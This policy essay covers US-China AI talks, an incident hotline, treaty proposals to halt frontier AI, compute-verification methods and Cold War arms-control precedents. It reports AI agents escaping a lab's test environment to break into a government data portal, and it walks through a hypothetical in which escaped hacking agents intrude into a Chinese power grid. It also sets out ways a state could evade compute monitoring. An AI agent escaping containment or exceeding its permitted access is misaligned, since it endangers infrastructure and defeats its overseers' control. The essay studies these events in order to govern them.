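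Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

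Bessent gave two versions of the military rule he announced the next day. In one, quoted by The Straits Times, humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, "no major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the first would clearly cover a drone that picks its own target. The Chinese account mentions only human control in general, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

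Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he gave no content, date or procedure for them.

### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether officials held the AI exchange that the presidents had promised for November. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was apparently not that exchange, since a caption in Gilad Abiri's article in the Chinese outlet Caixin, published five days later, still described the next dialogue as due that month. Only UDN gives the date of 27 November. It also reported that the two teams had already held several rounds of preparation on the agenda, topics and attendees, which makes a last-minute cancellation less likely.

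No confirmation appeared in the next week's coverage. *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*, published in The Business Times on 1 December, described an American advisory on the dangers of doing business in China, new Chinese export controls on advanced robots and an American plan for 20 per cent tariffs, but did not mention an AI session. Neither did *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*, published in Gulf News a few days later. The officials may have met quietly, or postponed the meeting while the dispute over chips got worse. Until one of the governments says the November exchange took place, it is safer to treat it as unconfirmed.

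Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, a collapse in trade talks could end it too. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Washington has warned that it could double the new tariffs if negotiations fail. The arrangement also has an advantage, since the officials in charge meet often and have other reasons to keep talking. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia.

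### The Shenzhen declaration and nuclear command

The meeting with Putin produced a separate document, *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which the White House published the same day. Neither ABC News' *China and Russia say they and US agree on UN reforms* (2026) nor the Arms Control Association lists anything on AI among the document's points.

The three-way nuclear dialogue could still cover AI in nuclear command and control, which would avoid one obstacle that other nuclear subjects face. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. The article in Global Times calls three-way negotiations "neither fair nor realistic" at this stage because the arsenals are so unequal. That objection applies to talks about warhead numbers, but a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear use would require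 the same of each state, whatever the size of its arsenal. Xi has already made that promise once, to an American president.

Russia was not part of that 2024 statement but could join by repeating it, which would take a single sentence and no inspections. Russia voted against the Assembly's text on nuclear command in 2025, but so did the United States, so that vote need not prevent Russia from joining.

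More detailed commitments would be difficult to apply to actual weapons. CSET gives the example of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that can operate autonomously and that, according to American intelligence, Russia planned to field by 2027. CSET imagines one losing its way and drifting into another state's waters. A Russian officer would presumably have ordered it to sea, so Moscow could say that a human had made the decision. The other two powers would mainly want to know whether anyone could still recall or disarm it. The three governments would need to specify when a person must decide, for instance when confirming a warning, ordering a launch and releasing a warhead.

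They could also brief one another on how they test their warning software, without handing over any code. This seems much less likely than the one-sentence promise, because how a state detects an attack is among its most closely guarded secrets, and a rival who learned which signals the software ignores would know how to hide a real strike.

The dialogue may not last. China and the United States met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but Beijing then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine. The three presidents' statement that a nuclear war cannot be won repeats one made by Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. The five main nuclear powers, including Russia, affirmed it in January 2022, weeks before the invasion. But the Arms Control Association noticed that in Shenzhen Xi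 left out China's usual condition that the two larger nuclear powers make deep cuts before it will join arms control. The omission is a small sign that Beijing wants to keep the talks open.

### An intruder in the power grid

In November, Christopher LaRoche described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists a situation that would be hard for the US-China channel to handle. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The Straits Times quotes him in its account of OpenAI's runaway agents, which had also broken into an Australian government data portal.

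In one hypothetical case, engineers at a provincial grid company in China see someone using an administrator's password to move through the network that controls their substations. The traffic comes from servers rented by an American AI laboratory. The laboratory is testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, and some of them have escaped the test environment. Nobody in Beijing knows this, and quite possibly nobody in Washington does either.

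The engineers cannot wait for diplomats, since an intruder with that access could open circuit breakers and black out a city. They can disconnect the control network from outside networks, but then they lose remote control of the substations and have to send out crews. Most of all, they need the Americans to tell them where else the agents are and whether they have stopped.

| Time since discovery | What the American side needs to convey | Who has to act | What Beijing could reasonably believe |
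|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | That an American system may be involved, and the name of a technical contact | Duty officers in both capitals, the laboratory's security staff | Very little, since an attacker could send the same message |
| 1 to 3 hours | The addresses and accounts the agents use, when the laboratory will shut them down, whether copies are running elsewhere | The laboratory, its cloud provider, both countries' cyber agencies | Rather more, if the traffic stops at the stated time |
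| 3 to 12 hours | Every machine the agents reached, every setting they changed, every password they stole, and their original task | The laboratory and the grid's engineers, through their governments | A good deal, if the list includes intrusions the engineers had missed |
| End of the first day | Whether any government body knew of the test, and what will prevent a repeat | Political leaders and military commands | It depends largely on how earlier incidents went |

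Officials should send the first message before anyone understands what has happened, because waiting for a full account would make it too late. They should also avoid guessing, since they may have to retract a guess, which would damage trust in the next message. They should therefore decide whether to send the first message based on the kind of system the agents have entered, which defenders can usually identify within minutes, rather than the amount of damage, which may take days to establish.

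The channel needs a desk that is staffed at all hours and has the authority to wake the head of security at a private company. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue, but a finance ministry does not normally monitor networks overnight, and Washington and Beijing are 12 or 13 hours apart, so office hours in one capital fall at night in the other. The channel also needs a link to the military. If the grid supplies an air base, Chinese officers will see the same intrusion and draw their own conclusions, so the same explanation must also go over the line that the planned memorandum would give the two armed forces.

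Suppose Chinese officials initially think that an attack is twice as likely as an accident, which puts the chance of an accident at 1/3. Washington calls and says it was an accident. A guilty government would make the same call as an innocent one, so the officials' estimate stays at 1/3.

Now suppose Washington sends the full list of machines and passwords, and the intrusion stops on schedule. An innocent government might manage this 60 per cent of the time, because the first hours are confused. An attacker would do it perhaps 5 per cent of the time, because it would be giving up its own access. The detailed message is therefore 12 times as likely after an accident as after an attack, and it raises the probability of an accident from 1/3 to 6/7, or about 86 per cent. A message is more persuasive the more an attacker would lose by sending it. These probabilities are made up, but the reasoning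 holds for others.

The same figures show that having a channel can also be dangerous. Once both governments have promised to report incidents, a missing report looks suspicious. An innocent government fails to send the detailed message 40 per cent of the time and an attacker 95 per cent of the time, so if no message arrives, the chance that the incident was an accident falls to about 17 per cent. A laboratory that cannot say within a few hours what its agents are doing would then make its own government look guilty. Promising to report incidents is safer if the government also requires its laboratories to keep records good enough to support those reports.

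The attacked grid company also takes a risk by asking for help, because it must say where it has seen the intruder, and a map of its breached substations would be useful to American military planners. It can limit this risk by sending only times, outside addresses and digital fingerprints of suspicious files, which let the laboratory search its own logs.

The case is harder when the model is Chinese and the target is American. Bessent already says that hackers are using dangerous Chinese models, so American officials would start with more suspicion. He wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes. But many Chinese models are open-weight. If a gang in a third country downloads one and uses it to attack a grid in Texas, Beijing may know nothing about it and cannot shut the model down. It would still be useful for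 American officials to call and ask about the attack, though the two governments would need to have agreed beforehand that the use of a Chinese model is not evidence that Beijing ordered it.

### What rivals can safely share

Governments can make a good outcome more likely in such a case by helping each other in advance to build AI that is easier to contain and explain. They hesitate because safety knowledge can be dual-use. CSET, which argues for cooperation with both China and Russia, admits that joint work on safety could help a rival field more effective military AI sooner.

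In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) consider, area by area, whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They conclude that shared protocols (agreed procedures for handling AI safely) and research on ways to verify claims about AI systems may be suitable areas.

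The table applies those three concerns to subjects that CSET or the two governments have raised, and to a few close relatives.

| Subject | What both sides would gain | What a rival might learn or exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Formats and triggers for incident reports | Faster and clearer warnings | Very little |
| Procedures for containing agents during tests | Fewer escapes | Possibly weak points in the other side's test environments |
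| Methods of testing for dangerous skills | Results that both can interpret | What the testers worry about, and in some fields hints on how to build the skill |
| Test results for particular models | Early warning of a dangerous model | How far ahead or behind the other side is |
| Tools for verifying claims about AI | A basis for later agreements | Flaws in the tool, though both sides can inspect it |
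| Research on reward hacking and human oversight | Systems that do what their operators want | How to make a commercial or military model more useful |

People who call for cooperation on safety often have in mind research on making AI obey its operators. This is one of the more awkward subjects in the table because the same research can also improve a company's product. For example, a company that prevents reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its trainers measure success, has both a safer model and a better product. Sharing procedures and report formats does less for safety but also gives away less. Testing methods fall in between, and Bessent says he expects to exchange them. The governments could share how they test but keep the scores to themselves, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, knowing that a rival is close behind can make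 a leader less careful.

During the Cold War, the United States developed permissive action links, coded locks that guard against unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and offered to share them. These locks make a rival's arsenal less likely to go off by mistake without making it more powerful. CSET cites this precedent and proposes that American, Chinese and Russian experts look for AI equivalents, such as failsafe mechanisms. An emergency stop for runaway AI agents would be one candidate, provided that sharing the design did not also reveal to a rival how to stop the sharing country's own agents.

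Much of the early work happens in Track 2 dialogues, talks between experts who do not speak officially for their governments. In Track 1.5 dialogues, officials also take part, either in a private capacity or alongside outside experts. Experts can admit uncertainty or suggest ideas without committing their governments. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, for example, Chinese and Western scientists proposed a list of red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Yuyuan Tantian spoke to a leading participant in US-China Track 2 talks and to others involved in AI in both countries, and found them more optimistic about cooperation than a few months earlier, though people who give their time to such talks are probably inclined to optimism.

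An idea from these meetings matters only if an official acts on it. CSET complained that no single office in Washington kept track of the dialogues, so the government might not know what its experts had discussed or where it could follow up. CSET also recommended precautions against spying and regular reviews of whether each dialogue was getting results. It wrote before the full-scale war, and Russia's part in this work has probably shrunk since then because Western governments have cut so many contacts. Technical talks with Russian experts would take fairly little to resume, and they would not require giving Russia a seat in the US-China dialogue.

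### Unanswered calls and empty talks

Sceptics have a good example of a crisis line failing. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. China and the United States have each suspended contacts to punish the other, as the interrupted nuclear talks show, and they tend to do so when tension is high and contact would be most useful.

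Whether a government takes a call depends partly on who needs it. In 2023 the Americans had fired, and the Chinese saw a conversation as a favour to the Americans. In the grid example, China is the victim and badly wants information that only the caller has. Without it, Chinese engineers would have to search for the agents by themselves. A government might still refuse a minister's call for political reasons, but it would have less reason to stop a duty engineer from reading a list of addresses. The technical desk should therefore be separate from the diplomats and exchange routine messages every week. Washington and Moscow kept the 1963 hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement through periods of very bad relations.

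This does not fully answer the objection. Suspicion would be greatest in a crisis over Taiwan, when a Chinese officer could well suspect that the list of addresses was a trick to make him look in the wrong place. A channel will help most with accidents that happen in fairly calm times.

Critics also fear that talks will replace action. Trump can point to "joint guardrails" without content while continuing to oppose regulation, and legislators who want binding rules will find it harder to argue that nobody is dealing with the problem. Some already want far more than talks. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reported.

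The criticism succeeds only if the talks are holding back stronger measures that are otherwise available. That seems doubtful at present between the United States and China. Neither government has offered the other a cap on frontier AI, and the dialogue has not stopped Washington from tightening its chip controls or Beijing from proposing export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack. The worry is more serious for domestic regulation, because a legislature could require safety tests or incident reports without waiting for a foreign government. Jerry McNerney, a state senator in California, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could go first and build trust while federal cooperation moved slowly.

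The talks could also push governments towards domestic rules. Abiri suggests in Caixin that they should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. If each government required its own laboratories to log what their agents do and to report escapes within hours, it would have information to share when the other side called, and neither would need to admit the other's inspectors.

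A joint drill would show fairly quickly whether the two governments are serious. One side would announce an imaginary intrusion at an inconvenient hour, and both would record how long it took to reach someone with the authority to shut down a laboratory's servers. The drill would cost almost nothing and would not reveal any model's capabilities. In Miami, the governments could agree to hold one even if they have not finished defining what counts as an incident.

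## The case for a verified treaty on advanced AI

An incident channel would let governments explain an accident, but developers could keep building systems that nobody can control. Some researchers therefore call for a binding limit on AI, enforced by inspections. They expect the United States and China to try to cheat, so they design their proposals with that in mind.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task). The halt could last for decades.

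The proposed treaty's main limit is on training, the computation that produces a model. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The ban would rule out new models on the scale of the Chinese DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

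The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. Plan A aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises its timetable, in which the two powers agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

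The two proposals differ over whether to build AI that can automate AI research. MIRI wants to stop before that point. Plan A's supporters would build such systems, guard them in sealed data centres and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Some governments want an international inspectorate but have not settled on a limit. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called on the UN to consider a body that could set standards and verify compliance, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). More than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October (PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026)). The leaders of the United States and China did not sign it. MIRI concedes that its proposed treaty lacks political support and suggests starting with confidence-building measures.

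### Why proponents reject smaller steps

MIRI's case starts from the risk of extinction, which many experts put at around 10 per cent, according to Scher and colleagues. They argue that governments demand strict precautions against far smaller risks, such as those from nuclear power. Anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is nearer one in ten thousand will probably find the treaty far too burdensome.

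Even a government that accepted the 10 per cent figure might cheat. In the earlier inspection game, a 10 per cent chance of losing everything lowers the value of racing alone from 5 to 4.5, which is still more than the 4 from mutual restraint. But to deter cheating, inspectors would then need to catch only one violation in five instead of one in three.

Scher and colleagues also think partial measures would fail for practical reasons. If the United States paused alone, they expect a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If governments waited for clear signs of danger, they might act too late, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Defences might not keep up, since some biological weapons could remain cheaper to use than to defend against.

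Many AI companies hope that AI will do the safety research. MIRI considers this a gamble because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to help. Plan A also relies on AI to do this research, but more cautiously, with the systems under constant monitoring and no pressure from competitors to rush.

### How big a forbidden site would be

Most verification proposals focus on compute because frontier AI needs so much of it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising places to check what developers are doing. A large training run needs a building full of chips and a power supply, which are easier to detect than algorithms that fit on a memory stick.

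A site that could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would be hard to hide from satellites or the local power company, because it would draw about 45 MW. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the site would have to perform roughly 1.3 × 10^19 operations a second. If each accelerator (a specialised AI chip) delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, the site would need about 32,000 of them. The 45 MW total assumes that each accelerator draws 1.4 kW, including its share of servers and cooling.

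The site needed for the run shrinks as algorithms improve. According to Scher and colleagues, developers have needed about a third as many operations each year as the year before to reach the same level of capability. The table applies that trend to the same run, holding chip speed constant.

| Years later | FLOP for the same capability | Accelerators for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
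| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 130 | 185 kW |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 | 21 kW |

After seven years, the run would fit on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft. Faster chips would shorten that time, and so would running it more slowly, since a violator who spread the original run over a year would need only about 8,000 accelerators.

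MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips mainly because a single discovery can be worth years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. A working ban on research would prevent further reductions of this kind. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how states could check such a ban, and notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Still, a ban on research is harder to check than a ban on data centers, and MIRI accepts that restricting research is normally bad policy.

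MIRI's lower limit of 10^24 FLOP gives more warning of dangerous progress but is harder to enforce. A run of that size needs only about 320 accelerators for 90 days and draws 450 kW. A permitted cluster of 16 accelerators would take about five years to reach that limit, but it would reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to begin, in 18 days.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at the American organisation RAND, divide verification into four questions:

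1. Did a data centre do the work that its owner declared?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the data centre do anything else?
4. Does the country have other data centres that it has not declared?

A cheat will exploit the question that inspectors answer worst. If inspectors catch 90 per cent of violations on three of the questions and 20 per cent on the fourth, the whole system is only about 20 per cent effective.

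States would begin by declaring their chips and data centres. Inspectors would visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Governments could do this now if they agreed to let inspectors in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). New chips are easier to track, because only a few factories can make them. Inspectors could follow a random sample of these chips from the factory until they are destroyed.

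A chip could also report its location by answering signals from servers around the world. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would show that the chip is near the server that sent the signal. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, but if its owner extracted the key, another device could answer in its place.

Older chips are harder to trace because many have changed hands and smuggled ones go unrecorded. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, gives the team's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In a country with a million accelerators, the missing 1.5 per cent would be 15,000. At the speed assumed above, those chips could complete the 10^26 run in just over six months.

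Plan A's defenders reply that a covert project of this size would need more than a decade to produce AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage. Producing such AI is a much larger task than completing one forbidden training run. *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects, and members of the plan's team had different intuitions about them.

A secret site leaves other traces. Satellites can photograph construction and detect heat, and suppliers know where they have sent cooling equipment and transformers. A determined state could build underground or underwater, but Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build underwater data centres, so the builders could become informants.

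A cheat could also spread the training across many small sites instead of building a large one. Twenty rooms with 16 chips each could reach MIRI's ban threshold in about 90 days if they worked as efficiently as one cluster. Each room would comply with the cap on unmonitored chips, and only the combined run would be illegal. The 10^26 run would need about 2,000 such rooms and therefore a much larger conspiracy. Improvements in distributed training make this kind of cheating easier, so Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips more than buildings. Buying 320 chips through 20 front companies would leave purchase records even if satellites couldn't spot the rooms.

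One proposal for chips that inspectors have found is to slow their connections to the outside. A group of 128 chips might exchange data quickly with each other but have only a slow link to other groups. That link could carry text to and from users, but not the large updates that chips exchange when they train a model together.

### Checking what the chips are running

Counting chips does not show whether they are being used to run models for customers or to train a forbidden one. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and think that, with enough development, each could be sufficient to answer all four questions, with the others as backup.

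| Layer | What it can catch | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | False records of what a chip ran | Work on chips whose owner has broken the security | On sale, but probably not safe against a state |
| Taps on the network between chips | Work that does not match the declared data traffic | Encrypted traffic without a key, links the tap cannot reach | Needs new equipment and analysis |
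| Power meters and other sensors, with partial re-running of jobs | Large undeclared jobs at known sites | Small jobs within the margin of error, well-forged records | Basic methods exist, but the full system does not |
| Whistleblower programmes | Schemes that involve many employees | A small, loyal team | Could start quickly |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | People who lie well | Could start quickly |
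| National intelligence | Projects in states that refuse to cooperate | Projects with very good security | In use for other weapons |

Security features inside the chip give the clearest view, because the chip records and signs what it has run. But the host owns the chip and may have made it. A graduate student with a laptop broke the security of one certified Intel device in 2020, and a government would have far greater resources. A serious hardware flaw could also mean replacing the chips, which would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each.

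Sensors outside the chip avoid some of these problems. Inspectors use power readings to estimate how much work the chips did, then subtract the declared jobs. Suppose a site has 10,000 accelerators, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. With a 5 per cent margin of error, the owner could hide 360,000 chip-hours a month, enough for about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Two months of hidden work would exceed MIRI's limit, whereas reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 16 years. Sensors accurate enough to enforce a high limit could therefore be too imprecise for a low one.

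Inspectors also need to know that the declared jobs are real. They can repeat a random stretch of a training run with the same code and data, and check whether the results roughly match. If 5 per cent of the stretches are false, checking 45 gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one false stretch. But a skilled cheat might forge a stretch that passes the test, and researchers are still working on ways to detect this.

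*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only totals, such as training FLOP, will not suffice. Even an accurate total does not fully measure the danger, because two runs of equal size can produce very different models if one developer has better algorithms or data. Inspectors would therefore also want to test the models.

### Letting inspectors in

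Such tests bring back the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Proponents would address it by running the tests on a machine that has access to the secrets but gives inspectors very little information. In the design Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies and runs a small computer cluster, so it can trust the results. The host controls the building around it, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave. The host's model goes into the cluster, and only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" comes out.

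A limited trial suggests that parts of this can work. Britain's AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests with the American company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, using security features in existing chips. However, these partners wanted the test to succeed. An American laboratory and a Chinese inspectorate would each assume that the other had tampered with the equipment, so both would need to examine its design and take apart random samples.

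Scher and Thiergart argue that when technology such as secure machines is not ready, giving inspectors more physical access can often replace it. This answers the objection that verification will take too long to build, but it exposes more secrets. A government that cannot accept foreign inspectors beside its servers will have to wait for better equipment.

The wait for verification technology could be long. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In July 2026 *Introducing Plan A* still put the necessary technology one to two years away. Both estimates may be correct for a well-funded programme, but the technology will remain that far off until someone funds one. Most other verification methods also need years of research.

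### Staff and spies

People who might report a violation are the best safeguard available now. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is then about 94 per cent if 287 people know, but 18 per cent if 20 do.

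A state that cheats would therefore keep its secret project's staff small and watch them closely. AI makes a small staff easier to manage with by taking over engineering work. An employee who exposes a secret state project may also face prison, in the United States as well as China. Baker and colleagues propose that employees meet inspectors in person at regular intervals, so that a meeting does not mark anyone as an informant. Employees could compare their employer's declarations with what they have seen, and could receive a reward for reporting a violation. These measures would help little if the security services were willing to punish a whole team.

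Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the host's permission. They might intercept a message about a hidden site, which inspectors could then ask to visit. But publishing the evidence may expose its source, and other members may not be convinced without seeing it. The layers are most useful together. For example, a state that wants to falsify its power-meter readings needs engineers to tamper with the meters, and those engineers may reveal the tampering.

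A suspicious reading could be a fault, so inspectors would first ask for an explanation and perhaps a temporary shutdown of the cluster. For a proven violation, Scher and colleagues propose sanctions and, if those fail, action to disrupt the project. This last step resembles the sabotage threats of mutual assured AI malfunction, but the members would have agreed beforehand on what counted as a violation and would have better evidence that one had occurred.

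### Models already in use

A ban on new training leaves existing models in use, including open-weight models that nobody can recall and that a small group can run or adapt with few chips. The six verification layers are meant for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. Checking smaller activities would mean monitoring far more computers, including ordinary people's.

Scher and colleagues answer that this is a reason to stop early. Once running a model is enough to cause catastrophe, governments must control its use as well as its training, which requires far more intrusive monitoring. In November 2025 they thought their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, and warned that delay would weaken it. The break-in at Hugging Face eight months later makes that warning more pressing. A treaty adopted now would have to settle whether companies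 could keep offering models with such hacking skills, and its inspectors could do little about comparable open-weight models.

### How long a pause can last

A pause also gets harder to enforce if countries keep adding compute while it lasts. Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind it that have both agreed to pause. If the follower secretly resumes on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it waits until month 24, it needs only 5.74 months, because it has more chips by then. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice and respond, so deterrence requires more monitoring. Eventually that monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

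In Gan's main example, the pause lasts 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if both sides also do matching safety research that each can verify. Without that research, halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes agreement impossible from the start. Plan A's pause would last 60 months.

These figures come from a scenario in which compute doubles every six months, and Gan does not present them as forecasts. The model counts only the resources spent on monitoring. A government that feared for its secrets would value the pause less and might leave it sooner.

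Members could also gain time by limiting chip production, which Baker and colleagues mention as a costly option. A more drastic treaty might require dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, and a state could then need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI rejects this in its draft because people would lose the benefits of the AI they already use, and relies on strong inspections instead.

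### What would end the limit

Governments will be reluctant to accept a limit if they cannot see how it ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares seven conditions for ending a limit, assuming a cap on training compute signed by China and the members of NATO. Finke's first criterion for judging them is accuracy, or whether the condition reflects AI having really become safe to develop. Next come sovereignty (each state's freedom to leave), ease of verification and precedent, in that order.

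| What could relax or end the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified in advance | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| One state's withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
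| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed end date is easy to check, but companies could spend the years before it preparing to race. If the limit instead lasted until incidents stopped, a state that wanted to keep it could stage one. An accident-free period under the limit would also provide little evidence about more powerful systems. If ending the agreement depended on a global project, any state whose membership the project required could keep the agreement from ending.

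Progress in safety is the most accurate condition, but governments would have to decide what counts as progress. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A council of experts could judge such evidence, though governments might disagree with its verdict or its idea of acceptable risk.

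Finke therefore recommends a limit lasting five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could respond if a non-signatory state began to catch up. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no such state could build frontier AI.

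MIRI envisions a much longer halt. Its conditions for ending the halt include years of demonstrated success in solving safety problems, expert consensus on the methods and strong controls against misuse. Its researchers think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. A government that wanted to resume development could refuse every condition proposed under Finke's rules and wait for the limit to expire. MIRI's approach has no such limit, so a government that benefited from the halt could try to prolong it by disputing whether AI was safe enough.

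Plan A has a timetable but has drawn a similar objection. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, argues that the plan covers how each side would see the other's compute but lacks procedures for making decisions. The United States and China could agree on how many chips each had and what every chip was running, and still disagree about when to raise the ceiling.

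## What the arms control precedents show

Supporters of limits on AI often cite the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union restricted some of their nuclear weapons while remaining rivals. Sceptics answer that the same history includes secret violations, abandoned treaties and limits that required little sacrifice. To judge between these views, it helps to ask four questions of each case: what the two sides feared, what they limited, how they checked compliance, and what happened.

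### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, though it had fewer than a dozen. Its delegate at the UN, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work, beginning with the uranium mines. Inspectors would look for secret plants in every country, and no state could veto a violator's punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were working.

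Washington feared that another country would promise not to build a bomb and then build one in secret. Moscow feared that it would have to open its territory and halt its own project while the Americans kept their weapons. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy the bombs and work out the controls later. The UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan needed Soviet consent and was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

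Whichever order they chose, one side had to take a large step before it could be sure the other would do its part. A halt to frontier AI would raise a milder version of this problem. MIRI's draft treaty lets people keep using existing models, so if the American ones are better at signing, China has to accept that lead and trust Washington not to exploit it. Better diplomacy might not have saved the Baruch Plan, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

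### Two agreements after the Cuban missile crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and both men feared a war that neither had chosen. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline. The agreement did not limit any weapons. Operators exchanged test messages day and night, so each side knew that the line worked.

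The line proved useful four years later, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship, Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American planes flying towards the area were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the planes were intervening in the war. The United States and China want their AI incident channel to serve much the same purpose. Soviet forces could check Johnson's message by watching where the planes went, but a message about runaway AI agents is believable only if it includes details that the victim can find in its own logs.

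The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963. Radioactive fallout from nuclear tests was turning up in milk, and it harmed people in the testing countries as well as abroad. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had discussed a ban on all tests, but distant instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to check doubtful cases, and Moscow offered three. The three countries settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could detect from afar. France and China did not sign.

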